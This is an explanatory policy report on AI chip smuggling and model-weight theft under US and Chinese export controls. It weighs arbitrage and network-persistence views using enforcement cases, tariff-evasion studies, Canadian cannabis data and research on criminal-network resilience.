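# Would smuggling networks for AI chips and stolen model weights outlast the controls that created them?

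## Background: what is controlled and how controlled goods are diverted

AI chip smuggling means getting advanced computing chips to buyers whom export controls bar from having them. The trade dates from October 2022, when the United States began to require a licence for sales of its most powerful AI chips to China. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, gives a median estimate that smuggled chips made up roughly a third of China's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Model weights, the files that hold a trained AI system, raise a related problem because a thief or an insider can copy them without shipping anything.

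People who smuggle controlled goods need firms, contacts, routes and trust, and they work under rules that governments keep changing. There is disagreement about what happens to their networks when a control ends. Some think smuggling stops once it is no longer profitable. Others think a network that took years to build will find other work. Still others think a government that badly wants the goods will keep its suppliers going whatever the rules. The answer depends partly on what exactly governments control, where goods are diverted between factory and buyer, and which rules changed and when.

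### Chips, servers and weights

An AI chip is a processor built to do many multiplications and additions at once, which make up most of the work of training and running an AI model. Nvidia, a Californian company, designs most of the chips that smugglers want. Its main recent products are the A100, H100, H200 and the newer Blackwell generation, which includes the B200. It also designed two weaker chips, the H800 and H20, for sale in China.

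AI chips are usually shipped inside servers, machines that typically combine eight chips with memory, power supplies, cooling and fast links. A data centre joins thousands of these servers into one system. A thousand H100s fill 125 servers, which together weigh more than ten tonnes.

Because the chips differ so much in power, analysts convert counts of them into H100-equivalents (H100e), which compare each chip with an H100 by peak 8-bit operations per second. An H100 performs about 2,000 trillion of these. Epoch AI counts 400 A100s in one smuggling case as 126 H100e, a little under a third each, while a B200 counts for more than two. The unit doesn't account for memory speed, which matters more for running a finished model than for training a new one. The H20 has only about 15 percent of the H100's peak 8-bit rate but faster memory, so H100e understates how useful a shipment of H20s would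 be for running models.

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Training can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, but the resulting weights are stored in ordinary files. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a drive the size of a matchbox. Anyone with the files and enough chips can run the model without its developer's knowledge. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download (open-weight models), while others keep them on their own servers and sell access over the internet (closed models). A rival can gain some of a closed model's ability without the files by training its own model on the closed model's answers. This is called distillation.

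The American case for controlling chips rests on what buyers could do with the AI models. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, lists weapons of mass destruction, advanced conventional weapons, cyber-espionage, disruptive cyberattacks, theft of algorithms and disinformation. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, describes another motive, which is that states want to keep a lead in the most powerful chips as a source of geopolitical and technological advantage. The motive affects how long controls are likely to last. A government might drop a rule aimed at particular weapons once it had other safeguards against them, but a rule meant to preserve a lead has no obvious end date as long as the race goes on.

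### From the designer to the end user

Nvidia designs its chips, but contract manufacturers make them, chiefly TSMC in Taiwan. Packaging firms then join each processor to stacks of fast memory. A chip that never enters the United States can still need a US licence, because the foreign direct product rule extends American licensing to goods made abroad with American technology. The requirement covers the first export, any later shipment from one foreign country to another, and in some cases a transfer between two companies in the same country.

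Diversion means sending a lawfully sold good on to a buyer or country for which the seller had no licence. A barred company can attempt something similar as early as the manufacturing stage, by having its chip design made under another firm's name. BIS therefore makes manufacturers presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data-centre chip unless they can show otherwise, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in a note to clients, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

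Most known diversion happens after the chips have been built into servers. Builders such as Supermicro, Dell and Asus sell the servers to distributors, to cloud companies and directly to large users. A front company, which buys in its own name to hide the real buyer, can place an order that looks like any other. US prosecutors allege that Supermicro employees diverted $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips through such a company. A distributor can also sell to a broker who sells to another broker, and each sale adds another set of papers between the maker and the destination. Chips can also be diverted through cloud companies, which rent out computing power from their own data centres. These companies have good reason to import tens of thousands of chips, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether all of them are still in the data centres.

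The last stage is the end user, the organisation that is supposed to run the chips. The declared end user may be a shell company, or a real firm that plans to resell the chips. Some end users in China have not disguised themselves, and C4ADS found universities and research institutions there acquiring restricted Nvidia chips directly.

Smugglers also benefit from transshipment, the movement of goods through a third country on the way to their real destination. It is ordinary commercial practice in ports such as Singapore, so illegal shipments are hard to spot among the many legal ones. Once the servers are in China, they enter a gray market, meaning open or semi-open resale outside the maker's authorised channels. Chinese law does not forbid the sale of chips that the United States controls, as Epoch AI points out, so sellers there can advertise. A chip-smuggling network therefore has a hidden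 part, which gets chips out of the legal supply chain, and a visible part, which resells them inside China. People in the hidden part risk prison in the United States and several other countries, while the resellers mostly risk only losing their stock. A change in American law would affect the resellers only through the price of the chips.

Governments and companies can detect diversion in a few ways. In an end-use check, an inspector visits to confirm that a good is where its buyer said it would be and that the buyer is using it as declared. Statisticians can look for a mirror-trade gap, a difference between the exports one country records and the imports its partner records for the same trade. Location verification, a newer technique, lets a chip's owner show the chip's approximate location using the time it takes to answer signals.

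A Chinese company that rents computing power from a data centre in Malaysia gets much of what a smuggled chip would provide, without anyone moving or diverting a chip. US rules generally permitted such rentals when Epoch AI published its estimate in April 2026, and the estimate excludes them.

### US chip rules from 2022 to 2026

Six decisions matter most for what follows.

- October 2022: the Biden administration barred sales to China of chips above set limits for both computing power and data-transfer speed, and Nvidia answered with the H800, which stayed just under them, as told in The Economist's *How China is still getting its hands on Nvidia’s gear*.
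- October 2023: BIS tightened the rule so that too much computing power was enough by itself to bar a chip, and Nvidia answered with the H20.
- April 2025: BIS imposed a licence requirement on the H20 as well.
- July 2025: the US government lifted the H20 restriction, after which China restricted imports of the chip.
- December 2025: President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20, to approved customers in China.
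- November 2026: BIS extended licensing to foreign data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to companies based in China, and to chip sales in five countries where it sees a high risk of diversion.

The list leaves out smaller revisions, such as a December 2024 rule that widened US jurisdiction over foreign-made chips and chipmaking tools (Cleary Trade Watch, 2025). Morrison Foerster describes controls as expanding "in fits and starts" over the long term, which seems right. Both loosenings applied to chips that were no longer Nvidia's best, and Blackwell chips still required a licence each time. No US government has yet lifted the controls on AI chips as a whole, so nobody has been able to observe what a chip-smuggling network does after a full repeal. The closest evidence comes from partial changes in the chip rules and from embargoes on other goods.

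### Whether any law controls model weights

For a few months in 2025, it looked as though model weights would have export rules much like those for chips. BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January of that year, in the last days of the Biden administration. The rule set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and added an entry to the control list, 4E091, for the weights of the most heavily trained closed models. It did not cover open-weight models. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025).

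The rule never took practical effect. That May, the new head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told enforcement officials not to apply it (Akin Gump, *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*). It remained in the regulations for another year and a half, until the November 2026 rule formally rescinded it and deleted most of its provisions, including entry 4E091. No entry on the US control list now names model weights.

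BIS can still impose a licence requirement on a single company's goods, without a general rule, by sending the company an "is-informed" letter. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent one to Anthropic, an American AI developer, requiring a licence before any foreign person, anywhere in the world, could have access to the company's Mythos and Fable models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern, but the company understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass the model's safeguards. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

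The letter's legal basis was new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the Diffusion Rule had covered weights, whereas the letter treated the model itself as the controlled item and counted remote use of it as an export. BIS had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred, and a bill to give it authority over remote access was still before Congress. One of Anthropic's customers sued. On 30 June, before the legal question was resolved, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ended the control after 18 days, writing that a licence was "no longer required" in a letter quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

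The United States has no standing export control aimed at weights, but it has shown that it is willing to improvise one at short notice. The letter relied on two provisions, which concern emerging technologies and goods at risk of reaching foreign military intelligence. Mayer Brown expects that officials could use the same reasoning against other developers. Such controls would not help with weights that are already public, because developers lose control of them once they publish (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

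Repealing every export control on AI would remove the reason to smuggle chips but leave the reason to steal model weights almost unchanged. A smuggled server is contraband because of an export rule, and without that rule the same server would be an ordinary import. Stealing weights would still be illegal under trade secret and computer intrusion laws, and the developer's own security would still be the everyday obstacle to theft.

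On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. Fourteen would be prohibited and 26 restricted, which allows export under licence. The prohibitions on model technology are narrow. They would cover the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) that serve defence, central government or critical information networks, according to *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), a report in the state-run newspaper Global Times.

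The draft has wide exemptions. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that it covers a company that installs a restricted model on machines abroad but not one that lets foreigners use the model through a website, an app or a programming interface. The draft also exempts technology already public through open-source releases or research papers, and it promises simpler licensing for future open-source exports. The ministries took comments until 15 November and had not yet issued a final list. However, EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) reports that companies have had to register some transfers in advance since the day the draft appeared.

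If the list takes effect in this form, China will be both the main destination for smuggled AI chips and a country from which someone might want to smuggle a model. Demand for smuggled Chinese models is likely to be small at first, because the best-known ones are free to download and the exemption for public technology protects that. It would grow if Chinese developers stopped publishing their strongest models. In July, the commerce ministry had already asked companies for their views on controls on models, training data and chip designs, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026).

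### Three ways a control can change

Smugglers can face three kinds of change. A government can loosen a control, as the United States did for the H20 in July 2025, or tighten one, as it did in October 2023. Buyers can also stop caring about a control that hasn't changed because they have found a substitute. For chips, the substitutes are Chinese-made processors and computing power rented abroad. For closed weights, they are open models of similar quality and distillation.

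The effect of each change depends on the smuggler's costs and the price gap, which is the difference between what a controlled good costs where it is legal and what it sells for where it is barred. Epoch AI allows for resale prices of one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, so servers bought for $10 million might leave a gap of $5 million to $10 million. The smuggler must use that money to cover the running cost, which is the yearly expense of staying in operation, such as shipping, bribes, brokers' cuts and rent on an office for a front company. The setup cost is what the smuggler spent once, on creating the firms and finding people to trust, and cannot recover by leaving the business. A newcomer needs a gap that covers both costs, but an established smuggler needs to cover only the running cost and so may stay in business when the gap is too small to attract anyone new.

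| Change | If profit alone drives the trade | If networks outlast their first purpose | If a state sustains its suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control loosened | Smuggling shrinks as the price gap does | Chip volumes fall, but the same people move other goods or wait | The state keeps some channels open in case the rules tighten again |
| Control tightened | Smuggling grows, with many new entrants | Smuggling grows fast, mostly through people already in the trade | The state adds money or protection where the market falls short |
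| Substitute found | Smuggling fades although the ban remains | The network looks for another good to carry | The state drops its suppliers only once it trusts the substitute |

Of the three changes, tighter controls are the least useful for telling the views apart, because under all of them smuggling, or at least the incentive to smuggle, should increase. The views can still differ on who does the smuggling. Tighter controls also cause displacement, the shift of illicit trade to another route, good or seller when the authorities block one. An official who watches only the old route may mistake this for a decline. Loosening the controls is a better test, because the views differ on whether the people involved would disband. A good substitute for the chips would be better still, because it would remove the demand without changing the law, so anyone who carried on would have to have a reason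 other than the chips.

The official date of a change can be misleading, however. Washington lifted its restriction on the H20 in July 2025, but Beijing's limits on imports kept legal supply from recovering, and Epoch AI could not tell whether gray-market sales picked up again as a result. Little changed for a buyer in Shenzhen who still could not get the chip legally.

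## The view that smuggling ends when the price gap closes

The simplest account of chip smuggling treats it as arbitrage, buying something where it is cheap and selling it where it is expensive. An export rule makes a chip scarce in China, which raises its price there enough to make smuggling profitable. On this account, only money ties the smugglers to the chip trade and to one another. If the rule is lifted or a good substitute arrives, the Chinese price falls back towards the world price and they stop.

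People who want the United States to sell chips to China often rely on this argument. Phil Kerpen, president of the advocacy group American Commitment, wrote in The Washington Times in May 2026 that direct sales are a "lower-risk, lower-cost alternative to cloning and smuggling". Kerpen argues that when Washington restricts older chips, buyers and middlemen have less reason to stay in channels that regulators can see. Kerpen also thinks governments will fail to stop chip smuggling, as they failed to stop the drug trade.

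Some opponents of the sales also think buyers would leave the smugglers if they could order the same chip legally. One of them, in an opinion piece in The Hill against allowing the H20 into China, conceded that Chinese buyers had been getting Nvidia chips on the black market, but objected that they would now get more of them, sooner and for less money, by buying from Nvidia. The two writers disagree about whether this shift to legal purchases would be good for the United States.

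### How many shipments a smuggler can afford to lose

A little arithmetic shows how wide the price gap has to be. Suppose a smuggler sends many identical shipments and loses some of them to customs officers, thieves or dishonest partners. The smuggler pays the purchase price and the running costs of every shipment, but earns the resale price only on those that arrive. The business breaks even when

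(1 − share lost) × resale price = purchase price + running costs

which rearranges to

share lost at break-even = 1 − (purchase price + running costs) ÷ resale price

Ignoring running costs, the share of shipments a smuggler could lose and still break even differs widely between two deals in Epoch AI's table of reported cases. In one, about 2,000 chips with a manufacturer's price of about $50 million resold for $103 million, so the break-even loss rate is 51 percent (1 − 50/103). In the other, 4,800 chips with a manufacturer's price of $180 million resold for $230 million, and the rate is 22 percent. The second deal tied up more than three times as much money for a slightly smaller gross profit, $50 million against $53 million.

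Both rates are probably too high. A smuggler who bought through brokers would have paid more than the manufacturer's price. Running costs also lower the rates, to 41 and 12 percent if they take a tenth of the resale price. And the formula treats a seized shipment only as lost money, although a seizure can also lead to arrests that end the business.

The formula also helps explain why someone who holds this view might expect little from enforcement. Seizures reduce supply, so the chips that get through sell for more. The black-market price of Nvidia's DGX B300 server doubled in six months to more than 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) in 2026, after an American crackdown on smuggling and a Chinese customs freeze on legally approved chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*, which cites the Financial Times. If the resale price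 in the $180 million deal had doubled while costs stayed the same, the break-even rate would have risen from 22 percent to 61 percent. Costs presumably also rise during a crackdown, so the real increase would be smaller.

Legal sales push the resale price down. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, cites reports that Chinese buyers could get the H200 for $27,000 when American online prices ran from about $30,000 to $34,000. A smuggler who paid $30,000 for an H200 could not profit by selling it to anyone able to buy one legally for $27,000, even if every shipment arrived.

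Taxes can reopen part of the gap, though. *Export Controls*, from the think tank CSIS, describes how H200s bound for China travel from Taiwan through the United States so that the US government can collect a 25 percent tariff on them. If Chinese buyers had to pay the whole tariff on top of the $27,000, the legal price would be $33,750. The smuggler with the $30,000 chip could then match that price and break even after losing 11 percent of shipments, not counting running costs.

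An offer of legal sales also has no effect on the black market until chips arrive. Nvidia had sold no H200s to China by 24 February 2026, two months after President Trump decided to allow the sales, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). Kerpen acknowledged in May that nobody had yet completed a sale, and blamed both Chinese and American policy.

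### Tariff evasion between Hong Kong and China

Economists have better data on tariff evasion than on violations of export bans, and the incentive is similar. A tariff creates a gap between the price of taxed goods and the cost of goods that evade the tax. Because tariffs vary from product to product, researchers can check whether evasion varies with them.

In *Tax Rates and Tax Evasion*, Fisman and Wei (2004) measured the mirror-trade gap in Hong Kong's exports to China and compared the gap for each product with the Chinese tax on it. Across 1,663 products in 1998, the gap was about 3 percent larger for each extra percentage point of tax. They calculated that raising the tax above its average of 36 percent would have reduced revenue, because importers would have declared so much less.

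Many of these importers described a highly taxed good as a similar one with a lower rate. In 1996, the highest and lowest rates within narrow furniture categories differed by 20 percentage points on average, and the evasion gap was 64 percent higher for the most heavily taxed items than for the least taxed. The Chinese government made the furniture rates uniform in 1997, which removed the incentive to misdescribe them. Within about a year, the difference in the evasion gap shrank to about 3 percent, very close to what the arbitrage view predicts.

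Two other results support this reading. For products that entered China wholly exempt from tariffs, the official tax rate had no effect on the gap. Evasion hardly responded to tax rates below the median of 34 percent but rose steeply just above it. Fisman and Wei point out that a fixed cost of evading would produce this pattern, since importers would evade only when the tax they saved covered that cost. However, tax rates explained only about 2 percent of the variation in the gap across products, so the study describes the average product and is a poor guide to any single one.

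Writing the wrong description on a customs form is very different from moving servers through front companies. *Outsourcing Tariff Evasion*, a later study by Fisman, Moustakerski and Wei (2008), is closer to the chip trade because it concerns middlemen. China charged the same tariff on a good whether it came directly or through Hong Kong, so the indirect route offered no legal tax advantage. Even so, goods with higher tariffs were more likely to come through Hong Kong. In data on 29 exporting countries from 1996 to 2001, each extra percentage point of tariff added 0.29 percentage points to the share of a product's trade that went through Hong Kong. At the average tariff of 19 percent, that comes to 5.5 percentage points, or almost a quarter of the Hong Kong trade.

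The likely reason is that exporters were paying specialists in Hong Kong to get goods past Chinese customs without the full duty. Fisman and colleagues quote a 1997 US Department of Agriculture report that put the price of bringing in a container of fresh fruit through "unofficial channels" at $4,000 to $6,000, usually much less than the official route cost.

China cut its average tariff from 23.6 percent to 15.8 percent during those years, and the share of trade going through Hong Kong fell from 26 percent to about 20 percent. The share fell most for the products with the largest tariff cuts. But the tariff cuts seem to account for less than half of the overall fall. When the researchers compared each product in 2001 with the same product in 1996, they found that the share fell by 0.17 points for each point cut from the tariff. At that rate, the average cut explains 1.3 points of the nearly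 6-point fall, and the higher figure of 0.29 explains only 2.3.

The study is also about goods, so it cannot show what happened to the middlemen. They may have closed, or they may equally have carried on with the three-quarters of the Hong Kong trade that did not involve evading tariffs, and kept their contacts at the border.

### Cannabis in Canada since legalisation

Canada offers a test of full repeal. It legalised recreational cannabis on 17 October 2018. Virtually all sales before then were illegal, according to Statistics Canada's *Canada’s cannabis business since legalization* (2026), and legal sales reached 5.5 billion Canadian dollars in the 2024/25 fiscal year. The government has asked cannabis users every year where they usually get the drug, and Health Canada's *Canadian Cannabis Survey 2024* (2024) gives these answers:

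| Usual source (% of users) | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal shop or website | – | 37 | 54 | 64 | 69 | 73 | 72 |
| Illegal shop, website or dealer | 28 | 16 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Friends, family or acquaintances | 60 | 39 | 29 | 21 | 18 | 15 | 15 |

Illegal cannabis sellers lost most of their regular customers over about four years, and then the decline levelled off. Their product was cheaper than the legal one, an advantage that chip smugglers lack. Dried cannabis from illegal sources cost over $3 a gram less than legal cannabis in 2019 and $1.49 less in 2023, according to a study reported by the trade publication Business of Cannabis. The illegal share fell as that difference narrowed.

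Price was only part of the reason cannabis users moved to legal sellers. More legal shops opened over the same period, and they sold products such as capsules and drinks that illegal dealers rarely had. When Health Canada asked users in 2024 what most influenced where they bought, 30 percent said convenience and 23 percent said price. The price gap in the arbitrage view therefore has to include the trouble and risk of each way of buying. A Chinese company comparing a legal H200 with a smuggled one would also consider the warranty, delivery time and the paperwork its own government might demand.

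The illegal trade looks much stronger when measured by quantity. British Columbia estimates the legal share of its cannabis market by comparing legal sales with total consumption. Its *B.C. Cannabis Legal Market Strategy* (2026) puts that share at about 37 percent in 2021 and 61 percent in 2024, which leaves about 40 percent of consumption to the illicit market six years after legalisation. The province says illicit sellers keep their prices low by avoiding the rules on safe production.

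The two sets of figures are compatible. Health Canada counts people and British Columbia counts cannabis, so a heavy user who shops around for the lowest price has more effect on the provincial estimate. The provincial method would also count legal home-grown cannabis as illicit unless officials correct for it. Survey respondents may also be reluctant to admit buying from a dealer. Canadian users reported spending about $8 a month on illegal cannabis in 2024 and $53 on legal cannabis, so by their own account about 13 percent of their spending still went to illegal sellers.

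### Whether smugglers can live on a narrower gap

The main objection to the arbitrage view is that sellers who have already paid their setup costs can stay in business on a much smaller price gap than the one that led them to start. British Columbia's 40 percent is good evidence for this objection.

The usual reply is that illicit networks can survive, but only at a small scale. Canada's national figures give this some support. Figures quoted by the International Cannabis Business Conference, a trade group, put unlicensed production at $1.7 billion in April 2025, down 4 percent in a year, while licensed production had grown by 9.8 percent to $8.2 billion. The break-even formula also supports the reply. A smuggler who resells at 10 percent above cost only breaks even if one shipment in eleven is lost, before paying for anything else. Someone with almost no overheads, such as the college student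 in Epoch AI's table who reportedly dealt in six chips, might accept that. An organisation that has to pay for front companies and bribes in several countries probably could not. But two-fifths of a province's cannabis is not a small amount, so the reply is at best partly right for cannabis.

The view should hold better for chips than for cannabis. An illegal grower can produce cannabis for less than a licensed firm by skipping taxes and safety tests, but a chip smuggler cannot make an H200 and has to get it from the same supply chain as everyone else, usually at the lawful price or more, and then pay to smuggle it. If a Chinese company could order the chip directly, the smuggler could compete only by avoiding whatever tax, delay or paperwork came with the legal route. Smuggling of a freely sold chip should therefore shrink further than the illegal cannabis trade has. Epoch AI saw signs that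 demand for gray-market chips dipped when Washington allowed the H20 again in July 2025.

This view is weak because it assumes there is a single price gap to close. Permission to sell the H200 covers only approved customers, so a buyer American officials would refuse still has to pay the smuggler's price. A few such buyers with large budgets could support a network that the rest of the market no longer needed. The permission also covers only one chip. The H20 decision left the stronger chips restricted, and DigiTimes, a Taiwanese technology newspaper, reported that Chinese demand for the B200, H100 and H200 remained strong afterwards. Racks of eight B200s were selling in China for 3 million to 3.5 million yuan, about 50 percent above the standard price. Ignoring running costs, a smuggler could lose a third of shipments at that markup and still break even.

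## The view that smuggling networks outlast the rules that created them

People start smuggling because of the price gap, but the gap may explain less about when they stop, because by the time a rule changes they have suppliers, buyers and often protectors they lacked at the start. On this view, loosening a control cuts smugglers' income but leaves them and their contacts in place. They can then accept smaller profits, wait for the rules to tighten again, or smuggle something else.

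### What an embargo leaves behind

The political scientist Peter Andreas made this argument in *Criminalizing Consequences of Sanctions* (2005), using the 1990s sanctions on Yugoslavia as his main case. A government under embargo needs smugglers to bring in goods, and the smugglers need officials who will let them. Political leaders, organised criminals and smugglers in the target country and its neighbours come to depend on one another. Andreas argues that this "symbiosis" can outlast the sanctions and continue to produce corruption and crime.

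Andreas's *The Clandestine Political Economy of War and Peace in Bosnia* (2004), which draws on 45 interviews in Bosnia and Croatia, traces the postwar smuggling economy to political protection and trading contacts built up during the war. Some wartime suppliers had by then joined a new elite with close ties to the government, according to a 2002 talk by Andreas summarised in the Wilson Center's *Criminalized Conflict*. They no longer needed to buy protection from politicians because they had political influence themselves. Andreas also suggested that some people had an interest in keeping the embargo because they profited from evading it. The political scientist Daniel Drezner, summarising the 2005 study in a passage quoted in The Dish's *The Problem With Sanctions* (2009), notes that evading sanctions also encourages businesspeople and officials to disregard the law.

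Some statistical evidence supports the idea that sanctions create illicit channels. Lynch (2025), in *Breaking Bad*, studied 205 countries and territories from 2000 to 2018 and found that sanctions were associated with larger flows of money to offshore financial centres, most strongly for sanctions that restricted trade or finance. Offshore money is an imperfect measure of illicit money because much of it is legal. The result also concerns the start of sanctions, and for what happens after they end, Lynch relies on Andreas, who found that illicit finance remained common in Serbia well after the Milosevic regime fell.

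The argument fits AI chips less well than it fits Yugoslavia, which faced sanctions on most of its trade. Croatia faced only an arms embargo, and the criminalising effects there were substantial but narrower. Controls on a few models of chip are narrower than an arms embargo. And because Chinese law does not forbid the resale of these chips, dealers in China have had little need to corrupt anyone. That could change now that Beijing restricts some imports itself, because smugglers may also have to get past Chinese customs.

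### Costs of entering and costs of staying

Smugglers might also persist for purely commercial reasons, as legal firms do. Dixit (1992), in *Investment and Hysteresis*, observes that firms wait to enter a market until prices are well above their long-run costs, then stay for long periods while losing money. They do both partly because they cannot recover the cost of entry by leaving. *Hysteresis losses in economics* (2015), which credits the theory to papers that Dixit, Baldwin and Krugman published in 1989, gives market research, distribution networks and hiring new staff as examples of such costs. Like a smuggler's setup cost, they matter when a firm is deciding whether to enter but not when it is deciding whether to leave. Economists call the result hysteresis, meaning that the number of firms in a market depends on past prices as well as present ones.

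The same reasoning gives a smuggling network one threshold for entering and a lower one for staying. Its margin is a year's resale income minus what it paid for the chips, after the losses to seizure and theft that the break-even formula allowed for. Then

margin needed to enter = running cost + (required return × setup cost)

margin needed to stay = running cost

These invented figures illustrate the thresholds. A network costs $4 million to set up and $2 million a year to run, and its backers want a return of 25 percent a year on the setup money. A new network needs a margin of $3 million a year (2 + 0.25 × 4) to be worth setting up, while an existing one needs $2 million to keep running.

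Suppose a new export control produces margins of $5 million and several networks form. The government then loosens the control, and margins fall to $2.5 million. Each existing network still has $500,000 left after its running costs, so it carries on. A newcomer would earn the same $500,000 on an outlay of $4 million, a return of only 12.5 percent, so it stays out. If the control had been this mild from the start, nobody would have set up a network.

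Arrests would also have a more lasting effect after the control is loosened. While margins are above $3 million, somebody can profitably replace any network the police break up. Between $2 million and $3 million, nobody will, so each network they break up permanently shrinks the trade. Enforcement might therefore achieve more after a government relaxes a control than before, although the government would have less reason to fund it.

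The required return has to cover the chance that the business will end. If backers want 10 percent in ordinary profit and see a 15 percent chance each year that a rule change will finish the trade, they need a total return of roughly 25 percent. If erratic rules lead them to put that chance at 40 percent, they need 50 percent, and the entry threshold rises to $4 million. The threshold for staying doesn't change, so unpredictable rules deter newcomers more than they drive out established smugglers. The risk of prison, by contrast, is a running cost, because smugglers face it again every year. If they would want another $1 million a year to accept a higher risk, both thresholds rise by $1 million, and the network with a margin of $2.5 million closes.

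Smugglers who expect a control to tighten again may stay open even at a loss. At a margin of $1.6 million, the network in the example loses $400,000 a year, or $800,000 over two years. Closing would avoid those losses, but starting again later would cost another $4 million, five times as much. Ignoring interest, staying open is cheaper if the chance of margins returning to $3 million or more within two years is better than one in five.

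How long smugglers stay in business should therefore depend on whether they expect a change to last. *Sunk-Cost Hysteresis* (1989) shows mathematically that larger unrecoverable costs tend to widen the range between the two thresholds, and that established firms become more likely to leave when changes in market conditions are more persistent. American chip policy has given smugglers little reason to expect changes to last. Washington lifted its restriction on the H20 after only three months, so a smuggler who closed down in the summer of 2025 might reasonably have expected to regret it.

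All of this depends on the size of the setup cost. With the same running costs and required return, other setup costs give these results:

| Setup cost | Margin needed to enter | Margin needed to stay | Range in which only existing networks operate |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $2.025 million | $2 million | $25,000 |
| $1 million | $2.25 million | $2 million | $250,000 |
| $4 million | $3 million | $2 million | $1 million |
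| $20 million | $7 million | $2 million | $5 million |

Money spent on chips does not count towards the setup cost, because the smuggler gets it back by selling them. That makes the persistence view harder to apply to the largest operations. The two big deals in Epoch AI's table each made a gross profit of about $50 million. If margins that large collapsed, they would fall almost at once through a $1 million range in which only existing networks would keep operating, so being an old network would hardly matter. For the range to be even $10 million wide, a network would have to cost $40 million to set up. The entry-and-exit model is therefore most useful for partial loosenings that leave a modest margin, such as permission to sell one chip to some customers.

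### Networks that go quiet

Smugglers can also go dormant, which means they stop moving goods without disbanding. They no longer pay for shipping and bribes, and may need to pay only for a company registration, a little rent and the occasional favour to a contact. Dormancy could explain how a route that has been closed for years reopens quickly through the same people.

Suppose the network in the example can lie idle for $100,000 a year, instead of losing $400,000 a year by staying open, and can restart for $500,000. Its owners would restart once they expected a margin of about $2.1 million (2 + 0.25 × 0.5), well before any newcomer would enter. Five idle years would cost $500,000 but save $3.5 million if margins then recovered enough to justify building a network from nothing. Ignoring interest, waiting is worthwhile if the chance of such a recovery is better than one in seven.

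A dormant network is hard to distinguish from one that has broken up, because in both cases seizures fall and the goods stop arriving. Investigators could tell the difference only if the government tightened the control again and they could see who returned to smuggling. A fall in smuggling soon after a government loosens a control is therefore weak evidence that the people involved have dispersed.

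A network that lies low has problems besides paying rent. In KGOU's interview *Using Management Theory To Get Inside The Minds Of Terrorists, 'Dark' Networks* (2014), H. Brinton Milward, a political scientist at the University of Arizona, said that a terrorist group shows its enemies where it is when it acts, but loses the support of the people it claims to fight for if it hides. Smugglers have no such supporters, so hiding is easier for them, but they also have no cause to hold them together. A broker who has earned nothing for two years may take another job or talk to the police.

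Milward's example of a comeback is the African National Congress (ANC), the South African movement against apartheid. Police arrested Nelson Mandela in 1962 and most of the other leaders in a raid the following year, and by Milward's account the movement took 13 years to regain its former strength. That recovery was slow, but the ANC had lost its leaders to prison. Smugglers who stop because the profit margin has gone can keep in touch with whomever they choose, so they should be able to restart faster, provided the police have not already broken up the network.

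### How covert networks recover from losses

Milward and Jörg Raab called illegal networks that operate in secret "dark networks". *Dark networks as problems* (Raab and Milward, 2003) compared them with legal networks, using cases from drug trafficking, the diamond and weapons trades, and Al Qaeda. *A preliminary theory of dark network resilience* (Bakker, Raab and Milward, 2012) proposed an explanation of why some survive attack, based on three armed movements: the ANC's military wing, the FARC guerrillas in Colombia and the Tamil Tigers in Sri Lanka.

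In their account, a shock such as a wave of arrests changes a network's resources and its legitimacy, meaning how far people accept what it does. Those changes affect whether the network can replace lost members and connections, and whether it can balance dividing work among separate groups against coordinating them. A network that can still do both is resilient. *Configuring Legitimacy* (Schoon, Milward and Joosse, 2013) reports that legitimacy was a key predictor of resilience in the three cases. Chip smugglers may have some legitimacy in China, where resale is legal, but they have much less in the United States.

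Other researchers have looked more closely at how networks replace people. *Disrupting resilient criminal networks through data analysis*, a study of the Sicilian Mafia, stresses redundancy, or having several relationships that can do the same job. It notes that criminals often find replacements among relatives and existing acquaintances. *The Paradox of Intervention* (2025) describes a simulation by Duijn and colleagues in which people who had lost a contact looked for a new one through their social network. Afterwards, the average chain of contacts between two members was shorter than before. However, the simulation's rules made members seek replacements and kept the network connected, so the result is better evidence of how networks recover than of how often they do.

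A network's resilience also seems to depend on its type. *Explainable multi-agent learning for adaptive terrorist network disruption* (2026) cites comparisons in which networks held together by personal contact, such as the Mafia, were easier to damage by removing selected members than decentralised or ideological ones, but often recovered faster. A chip-smuggling network built on personal introductions would probably follow the Mafia's pattern more closely than that of an ideological movement.

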